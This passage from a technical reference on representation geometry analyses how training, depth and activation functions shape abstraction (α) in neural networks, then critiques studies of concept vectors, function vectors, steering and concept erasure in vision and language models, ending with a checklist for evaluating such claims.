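Yang and colleagues prove that, as the initial weights shrink, the highest α approaches 1 and the time spent near it grows without limit. A network can then look perfectly abstract for an entire training run even though its final α would be much lower. Small initial weights and early stopping can therefore produce abstraction from imperfect targets. α overshoots its final value only if *v*<sub>x</sub>*v*<sub>y</sub> is less than 1, because otherwise the interaction grows at least as fast as shape.

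Adding layers gives the targets more influence. For a linear network with *L* hidden layers that share the learning equally, the ratio in the last one becomes

$$q = v_x^{1/(L+1)}\; v_y^{L/(L+1)}$$

In the same example, the final α rises from 0.58 with one hidden layer to 0.68 with two, 0.74 with four and 0.78 with eight, but it can't exceed the targets' own 0.82. Within one network, α moves step by step from its value in the inputs to its value in the last layer. If the inputs are more abstract than the targets, α falls across the layers, and adding layers lowers the final α.

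To test these predictions outside the linear model, Yang and colleagues trained small ResNets on rendered scenes with two shapes and two colours. The floor and wall colours and the object's size and orientation varied at random. Across 20 runs with different random seeds, smaller initial weights gave a higher peak α in the last layer, and deeper networks had a higher final α. In a depth-8 network, α also increased from layer to layer. The tests support the predicted direction of each effect, but not the formulas' exact values.

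### How an activation function creates an interaction

The linear theory leaves out the activation function, whose effect is easiest to see in one neuron. Suppose the neuron's summed input is *sx* + *cy*, where *s* and *c* are +1 or −1 as before and *x* and *y* are its sensitivities to shape and colour. This input has no interaction. After an activation function *f*, the interaction in the neuron's output is

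$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left[f(x+y)+f(-x-y)-f(x-y)-f(y-x)\right]$$

For tanh, reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output, so the terms cancel and the interaction stays at zero. For ReLU, *f*(*z*) + *f*(−*z*) is the absolute value of *z*, and the interaction is half the smaller of |*x*| and |*y*|. With *x* = 2 and *y* = 1, for instance, the neuron outputs 3 for the red square, 1 for the blue square and 0 for both circles, so colour affects the output only for squares. A ReLU neuron that responds to only one concept creates no interaction.

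Adding a constant to the neuron's input changes this. If the constant is positive and large enough, ReLU is linear over the whole range of inputs. Tanh can create an interaction once its inputs are no longer centred on zero.

Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide layers, the activation function multiplies α by a factor between 0 and 1 if it is leaky ReLU (which includes ordinary ReLU) or erf (an S-shaped function much like tanh). These functions can therefore weaken abstraction but never strengthen it.

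ReLU can reduce α by more than half. Suppose a layer's summed inputs form a perfect square centred on zero, and its neurons have random, normally distributed sensitivities to shape and colour. By the paper's formulas, α then falls from 1 to 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47, after ReLU, but stays at 1 after erf. This explains part of the difference that Alleman and colleagues found between ReLU and tanh.

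The rest comes from learning. In a wide erf network, the final α before the activation function stays close to the linear formula. In a ReLU network it depends less on the targets and more on the inputs. The contrast is sharpest when the targets contain no interaction and shape and colour are equally strong:

| Interaction-to-shape ratio in the inputs | Final α, linear network | Final α, ReLU network (before ReLU) |
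|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| very large | 1 | close to −1 |

The threshold of 1 agrees with the proof by Wang and colleagues, which requires inputs to vary with the labels at least as strongly as with anything else. With two labels, the only other component of the class means is the interaction between them. The agreement is reassuring because the two theories use different methods. The random clusters in the earlier experiments have a ratio of about 1, right at the threshold.

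The attenuation law predicts that α usually falls after ReLU, but at the global minimum α is 1 there. The two results differ because the law assumes that the neurons' inputs are normally distributed and mix shape and colour at random. At the global minimum, each ReLU neuron responds to a single label and its input is never negative, so ReLU changes nothing. The weight penalty may drive this specialization. A trained ReLU network could be close to either extreme, so it is worth measuring α before and after ReLU.

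### Removing an activation function from trained models

The attenuation law suggests a way to get better concept vectors from a trained model. Yang and colleagues tried it on transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. To study one layer, they removed the activation function (GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU) from the block just before it, so that the block passed its values on unchanged, and reran the model.

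In the vision model DINOv3, tested on the same rendered scenes as the ResNets, removing GELU raised α for shape or left it unchanged in every layer. The experiment on the language model Gemma 4 E2B used 18 pairs of languages, with 80 word pairs for each, such as "man" and "hombre" for English and Spanish. Here the concept is language and the context is the meaning of the word. In the final residual stream, α increased for all 18 concepts. Linear probes generalized at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, but their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

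The test is only indirect evidence for the law. The proof doesn't cover GELU, although GELU also creates an interaction in neurons that mix two concepts. Removing GELU also changes the size of the block's output, and so its share of the residual stream, which could raise α even if the block mixes concepts in the same way. A control that rescaled the output but kept GELU would separate the two explanations. The method is for extracting vectors, not improving the model, because the altered block no longer computes what the model learned to use.

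### The missing account of factorization

The exact solutions cover only two concepts with two values each, and they rely on two-factor symmetry. Wang and colleagues allow any number of concepts, but they describe only the end state of training.

For factorization, the symmetry is the more serious restriction. It keeps *a* and *b* at right angles, so the theory of Yang and colleagues can describe how an interaction shrinks but not how slanted axes become perpendicular. This difference matters because training can end with α at 1 and the axes still slanted, as it does for the rhombus in the linear example. An experiment could fill part of this gap by training networks on pictures in which shape predicts colour to varying degrees, with and without a weight penalty, and tracking both α and the angle between *a* and *b*.

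## Judging claims about concepts in language and vision models

Most papers on trained models report cosines, probe accuracies or the effects of steering rather than the vectors *a*, *b* and *k*, and then call the representation "abstract", "orthogonal" or "disentangled". To tell which property the evidence supports, a reader has to check what the researchers subtracted or averaged before they compared anything.

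### What stable transfer requires

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, contains a theorem that yields both properties at once. It concerns an encoder whose output feeds one linear classifier per concept. The classifiers train on some combinations of concept values and must work on all of them. The paper states three requirements:

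1. Divisibility: for every combination of values, there is a region of the space that the classifiers assign to that combination.
2. Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations label every combination correctly.
3. Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Suppose each concept has two values and the classifiers learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. Uselis and colleagues prove that the encoder must then represent each input as a sum of one vector per concept, and that the difference vectors of different concepts must be orthogonal. They call the sum alone "linear factorization", which is this reference's additive code, with *k* = 0. Together, the sum and the orthogonality give a rectangle, or a box when there are more than two concepts. Such a code is both abstract and factorized in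 every context. Conversely, a code of this kind meets all three requirements.

A permitted set contains either one combination and every other that differs from it in a single concept, or half of all combinations plus one, chosen in any way. With two shapes and two colours, both rules allow any three of the four pictures. This case is small enough to prove directly.

Suppose the blue circle is missing from the training set. Gradient descent moves the shape classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is halfway between the red circle and the nearest point on the segment joining the two squares. The red circle is therefore as far from the boundary as the nearer square. Each of the four pictures is the only example of its shape in one of the training sets, and stability requires the boundary to be the same in every set. All four pictures must then be equally far from it, so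 changing the colour never moves activity towards or away from the shape boundary. Likewise, changing the shape never moves activity towards or away from the colour boundary.

One step across the shape boundary goes from the red circle to the nearest point on the segment between the squares. Another starts on the segment between the circles, at the point nearest to the red square, and ends at the red square. Both steps are perpendicular to the boundary and equally long, so they are the same vector. The red pictures have the highest reading on the colour classifier, so the first step cannot raise this reading and the second cannot lower it. Since the steps are the same vector, neither changes the reading. The first step therefore ends at the red square, which makes it the shape vector in red. The same argument gives the same vector for the blue pictures, so α is 1. Since this vector is perpendicular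 to the boundary, it is also perpendicular to both colour vectors.

### How much depends on stability

The paper shows that, without stability, linear classifiers can label every combination correctly even when the code is far from additive. Transferability is a stronger condition than the existence of such classifiers, but it still allows large departures from additivity. The table applies the three-picture test to noiseless codes in which *a* and *b* are equally long. In the codes with an interaction, *a*, *b* and *k* are orthogonal.

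| Code | α for shape | Correct on the missing picture | Largest turn of the shape boundary between training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | always | 0° |
| Parallelogram, 70° | 1 | always | 20° |
| Interaction, \|*k*\| = \|*a*\|/2 | 0.6 | always | 48° |
| Parallelogram, 50° | 1 | not always | 40° |
| Interaction, \|*k*\| = \|*a*\| | 0 | not always | 71° |

Transfer succeeds for any slant of less than 30 degrees, and for any interaction shorter than about 0.71 times *a*, which allows an α as low as 1/3. An encoder can therefore classify unseen combinations perfectly without being fully abstract or factorized. Requiring the boundary to stay exactly where it was after retraining rules out these intermediate codes.

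Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and suggest studying approximate versions. For the parallelograms in the table, the boundary turns by as much as the axes depart from a right angle, so a tolerance of 10 degrees would permit a slant of 10 degrees. In practice, one could measure stability by retraining a probe several times, leaving out different combinations each time, and measuring how far its weights turn.

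The theorem assumes that the encoder stays fixed and only the classifiers are retrained. It describes what an ideal encoder must look like but doesn't establish whether ordinary training produces one.

### What pretrained vision models satisfy

Uselis and colleagues tested image encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. Their three main datasets include every combination of values for four to seven concepts, such as shape, size and position. For each value of a concept, they averaged the embeddings of all images with that value and subtracted the concept's overall mean. They computed absolute cosines between the resulting directions.

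The average absolute cosine across concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in an untrained encoder, which suggests that training makes the directions more nearly orthogonal. They are still less orthogonal than random directions, which have an average absolute cosine of only 0.02 to 0.04 in spaces of 384 to 1,280 dimensions, the range of these models. Because the researchers averaged over contexts first, these figures are evidence only about the kind of orthogonality that the averaged factorization score measures.

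Unlike a parallelism score, the similarity within a concept, about 0.53 to 0.55, compares different values of that concept, such as small and large, after averaging over all contexts, so it does not measure abstraction. It is high when the values lie close to a line, and it also depends on the number of values. If a concept has *n* equally strong values whose vectors are unrelated, the expected similarity is 1/(*n* − 1), which is 0.5 for three values and 0.11 for ten. In another dataset, with 80 nouns and 80 adjectives, the similarity in one CLIP model was only 0.10 between nouns and 0.14 between adjectives, compared with 0.07 across the two concepts. These similarities do not measure whether the noun changes the effect of the adjective.

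The evidence on interactions comes from a different score, the share of the embeddings' variance (*R*²) that a sum of one vector per concept can explain. Uselis and colleagues compute it after keeping only the directions that linear probes for the concepts use and whitening them. The trained encoders scored 0.4 to 0.6, and the untrained baseline 0.12 to 0.42. Each main dataset has exactly one image per combination, so the variance left unexplained, roughly half for the trained encoders, consists of interactions between two or more concepts, including accidental features of single images. Because of the whitening, the interactions could be much smaller in the original embeddings. The score can't be converted into an α for any one concept, although α could be computed from the same images.

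The paper also reports that the unexplained variance is spread over many directions with none dominant, and cites this as evidence that the variance has no low-dimensional structure. But whitening makes such a spread almost inevitable. It gives each direction a total variance of 1, so if half of the variance is unexplained, that half must occupy at least half of the directions. Repeating the analysis without whitening would be more informative.

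To examine the link with generalization, Uselis and colleagues trained one linear classifier per concept on a tenth of the combinations and tested it on unseen combinations. Encoders with a higher *R*² were more accurate on all three datasets. The relation held for training fractions from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, although it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum.

This correlation agrees with the theory, but weakly represented concepts could also explain it. An encoder that barely represents a concept will classify it badly in unseen combinations. It will also tend to have a low *R*², because the probe for that concept picks up unrelated variation. In one of the paper's toy examples, the representation contains nothing about one of two concepts, and its whitened *R*² is only 0.56. Comparing encoders that are equally accurate on the combinations they trained on would show whether additivity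 matters beyond how strongly each concept is represented.

### Vectors that change with the format of a prompt

In work on language models, "abstract" often means invariant. One example comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small", and applies it to a new word. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found that a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, carry a compact representation of the task. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a function vector. Adding it to the model's activity made the model perform the task on inputs that did not resemble the original prompts, so they described function vectors as robust to changes in context.

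Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) qualified this description in *Causality ≠ Invariance*. They used seven relations between words, including antonym, synonym and singular–plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, through four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

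Opiełka and colleagues selected attention heads in two ways. Activation patching copies a head's output from an intact prompt into a run on a scrambled one and measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The heads with the largest effect form the function vector. The other method selects heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation, whatever their format. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector, although it is a whole representation rather than a difference between two means. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. No model had a head in the top five of both rankings, and at most four heads appeared in both top-20 lists.

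Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when they came from different formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but also retained some information about the format.

This shows that function vectors are not invariant to format, but they could still be abstract, because the cosines compare whole vectors, which include the effect of format. Suppose an additive code represents two relations in two formats as *m* ± *a* ± *b*, where *a* is the effect of the relation, *b* is the effect of the format, and *m*, *a* and *b* are orthogonal with lengths 3, 1 and 3.16. Two different relations in the same format have a cosine of 0.90, and the same relation in two formats has a cosine of 0, which reproduces the reported pattern. But the step from one relation to the other is 2*a*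 in both formats, so α is 1, and the code is also perfectly factorized. A test of abstraction would compare "antonym minus synonym" in multiple-choice prompts with "antonym minus synonym" in open questions.

The steering results need the same care. Opiełka and colleagues gave the models ambiguous prompts that mixed examples of another relation with English-to-French translation, and added a vector to push the model away from translating. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B originally preferred the French translation, and gave the English antonym "sweet" a probability of 2 percent. Adding a vector for the antonym relation changed the probabilities as follows:

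| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector, largest gain | Concept vector, gain for "sweet" |
|---|---|---|
| Open, English | "sweet", +56 points | +49 points |
| Open, French | "su", +31 points, and "dou", +27 points | +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts seems to have carried both the relation and the language. Adding the whole vector would have this effect even without an interaction, because the vector contains *b* as well as *a*. Subtracting the average vector for each format before steering would remove *b*. If the multiple-choice vector then raised the probability of "sweet", the format would have masked a direction that does transfer.

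The evidence that concept vectors are stable is of mixed quality. They are more similar across formats partly because their heads were selected by ranking them on that similarity. The steering results are more independent of this selection because they used different prompts. In those tests, concept vectors had a smaller effect than function vectors when the formats matched, but a more consistent effect when the formats differed. Concept vectors had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. The paper therefore supports a difference between heads that can start a task and heads that represent it similarly across formats. It does not establish how far either set is abstract in the sense of having parallel difference vectors.

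### Steering one concept and changing others

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering with a feature that appears to represent one concept changes only that concept. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), and controlled how strongly pairs of these concepts were correlated. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activity pattern as a combination of a limited number of features from a large set.

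Most features were sensitive to a single concept by standard correlational scores, although each concept was spread over many features. Steering results were less favourable. For each concept value, such as positive sentiment, Mueller and colleagues chose the feature with the largest estimated effect and set it to five times its maximum. They then used linear probes on the final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every value. Selectivity is the change in the log-odds of the intended value divided by the sum of the changes for all values of other concepts. Independence is the effect of a value's own feature on that value divided by the summed effects of other concepts' features on it.

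Across three types of autoencoder, the two models and two levels of correlation, mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 and mean independence from 0.21 to 0.42. These ratios depend on the number of values in the sum. For a sentiment feature, the sum has eight values, two each for voice and tense and four for domain. A selectivity of 0.3 then means that those eight values changed, on average, by about 40 percent as much as the intended value. A few features had much higher selectivity, up to 2.74.

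Despite these side effects, steering with two features at once had almost exactly the effect predicted by adding their separate effects (*R*² between 0.93 and 1.00). Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint and interpret the result as evidence that they act on non-overlapping subspaces with a cosine near zero. They conclude that acting on disjoint subspaces does not guarantee selective steering.

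The conclusion is right, but additivity doesn't measure the angle between steering vectors. If the layers after the intervention were linear, the effects on a linear probe would add up exactly for any two steering vectors, even ones 10 degrees apart. The test shows something closer to abstraction, meaning that a feature has the same effect whether or not the other feature is active. Low selectivity with additive effects is the pattern of a slanted parallelogram. *R*² could also be high despite a small interaction, if the separate effects are much larger.

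Orthogonal steering vectors would not have guaranteed selectivity either, because selectivity requires each steering vector to be orthogonal to the other concepts' readout weights. Suppose the steering vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second concept's readout weights are (0.5, 1). Steering the first concept then changes the second concept's readout half as much as steering the second concept does.

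The probes could cause part of the side effect. Mueller and colleagues argue against this because each probe predicted its own concept well and the other concepts only at chance. But a slanted code can pass that check. In the earlier 60-degree parallelogram, a shape probe with weights along *a* and its threshold at the overall mean identifies every shape correctly and predicts colour with 50 percent accuracy, yet adding 2*b* still changes its reading half as much as adding 2*a*. Measuring the angle between the steering vectors and the probe weights would show how much of the side effect comes from the probes.

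### What containment and purity can show

A related test is whether one can isolate a concept in a subspace and remove it. The disentanglement test by Naowarat and colleagues, described earlier, gives two scores, purity inside the subspace and interference outside it. They also measure containment by how accurately classifiers can read the concept inside its own subspace (retention) and outside it (leakage). They use one set of data to estimate the subspace, a second to train the classifiers and a third to test them.

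The concept-erasure method LEACE guarantees zero leakage on the data used to fit it, but it leaked information about speech concepts on new data. In the speech model HuBERT, a subspace could contain information about speech sounds while excluding information about the speaker, but a compact subspace for speakers was much harder to find when the test included unfamiliar voices. A claim that a model stores speaker identity in some subspace therefore needs a test on speakers whose voices were not used to find it.

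Even perfect scores on all four measures would not establish abstraction. In the example with three invented neurons, LEACE would identify neuron 1 as the shape subspace. Shape can be read from neuron 1, which contains no information about colour. Colour can still be read from neuron 2, and a logistic-regression classifier cannot recover shape from neurons 2 and 3. All four scores are therefore perfect, although α is 0.6 for shape and 0 for colour.

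High scores also do not establish right angles, because LEACE generally uses an oblique projection, which can move points onto a subspace at a slant. In the 60-degree parallelogram, it moves every point along *b* until it reaches the line through *a*, which removes the effect of colour completely. High scores do establish that a linear readout can isolate one concept from the other when the examples used to find it cover both.

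### An interaction with a meaning

Transfer can fail because the interaction represents something in its own right. Negation provides a simple example, with truth as the concept:

| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | Paris is in France | Paris is not in Italy |
| False | Paris is in Italy | Paris is not in France |

The interaction between truth and negation separates the two sentences about France from the two about Italy, so it indicates whether a sentence names the right country, whether or not it is negated. A language model could plausibly represent this strongly, because "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

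Suppose *a*, the effect of truth alone, has length 1, the interaction *k* has length 1.73 and is orthogonal to *a*, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Then α is −0.5. A probe trained on affirmative sentences misclassifies 2.3 percent of them, but 84 percent of negated ones even after re-centring, because it has mostly learned to detect matching names. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can use *a* alone and misclassifies 16 percent of either kind. The model in this example has a direction for truth that works in both contexts, but nobody could find it from affirmative sentences alone.

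Testing the affirmative probe on new topics would not expose the problem if the new sentences were also affirmative. A claim that a "truth direction" generalizes therefore depends on whether the test includes contexts that could reverse the effect. Accuracy well below 50 percent is more informative than accuracy at chance.

The same reasoning applies to reports that a linear probe can read the exclusive-or of two concepts from a model. Such a probe shows that *k* is not zero, but *k* could be tiny. If *a* has length 1, *k* has length 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, the probe is wrong only 0.6 percent of the time, while α is 0.98. The model also may not use the exclusive-or. A ReLU neuron that mixes two concepts produces an interaction as a by-product, so showing that the model uses it would require intervening along *k*.

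### Questions to ask of a claim

1. Which concept does the claim concern, and which contexts did the researchers compare?
2. Do the cosines compare differences between representations or whole representations? Whole representations include the effect of the context and say more about invariance.
3. Did the researchers average over contexts, and so remove the interaction, before measuring the angle between concepts?
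4. How large is the interaction compared with the concept's own component, and was the comparison made before or after whitening?
5. What would an untrained model, shuffled labels or random directions in the same number of dimensions have scored?
6. When a probe moved to a new context, did it keep its threshold? Look for separate accuracies in each direction of transfer, and for any that fall below chance.
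7. If the claim is about steering, how much did the readouts of other concepts change, and at what steering strength?
8. Would another way of estimating the subspace, or another reasonable choice of contexts, give the same answer?
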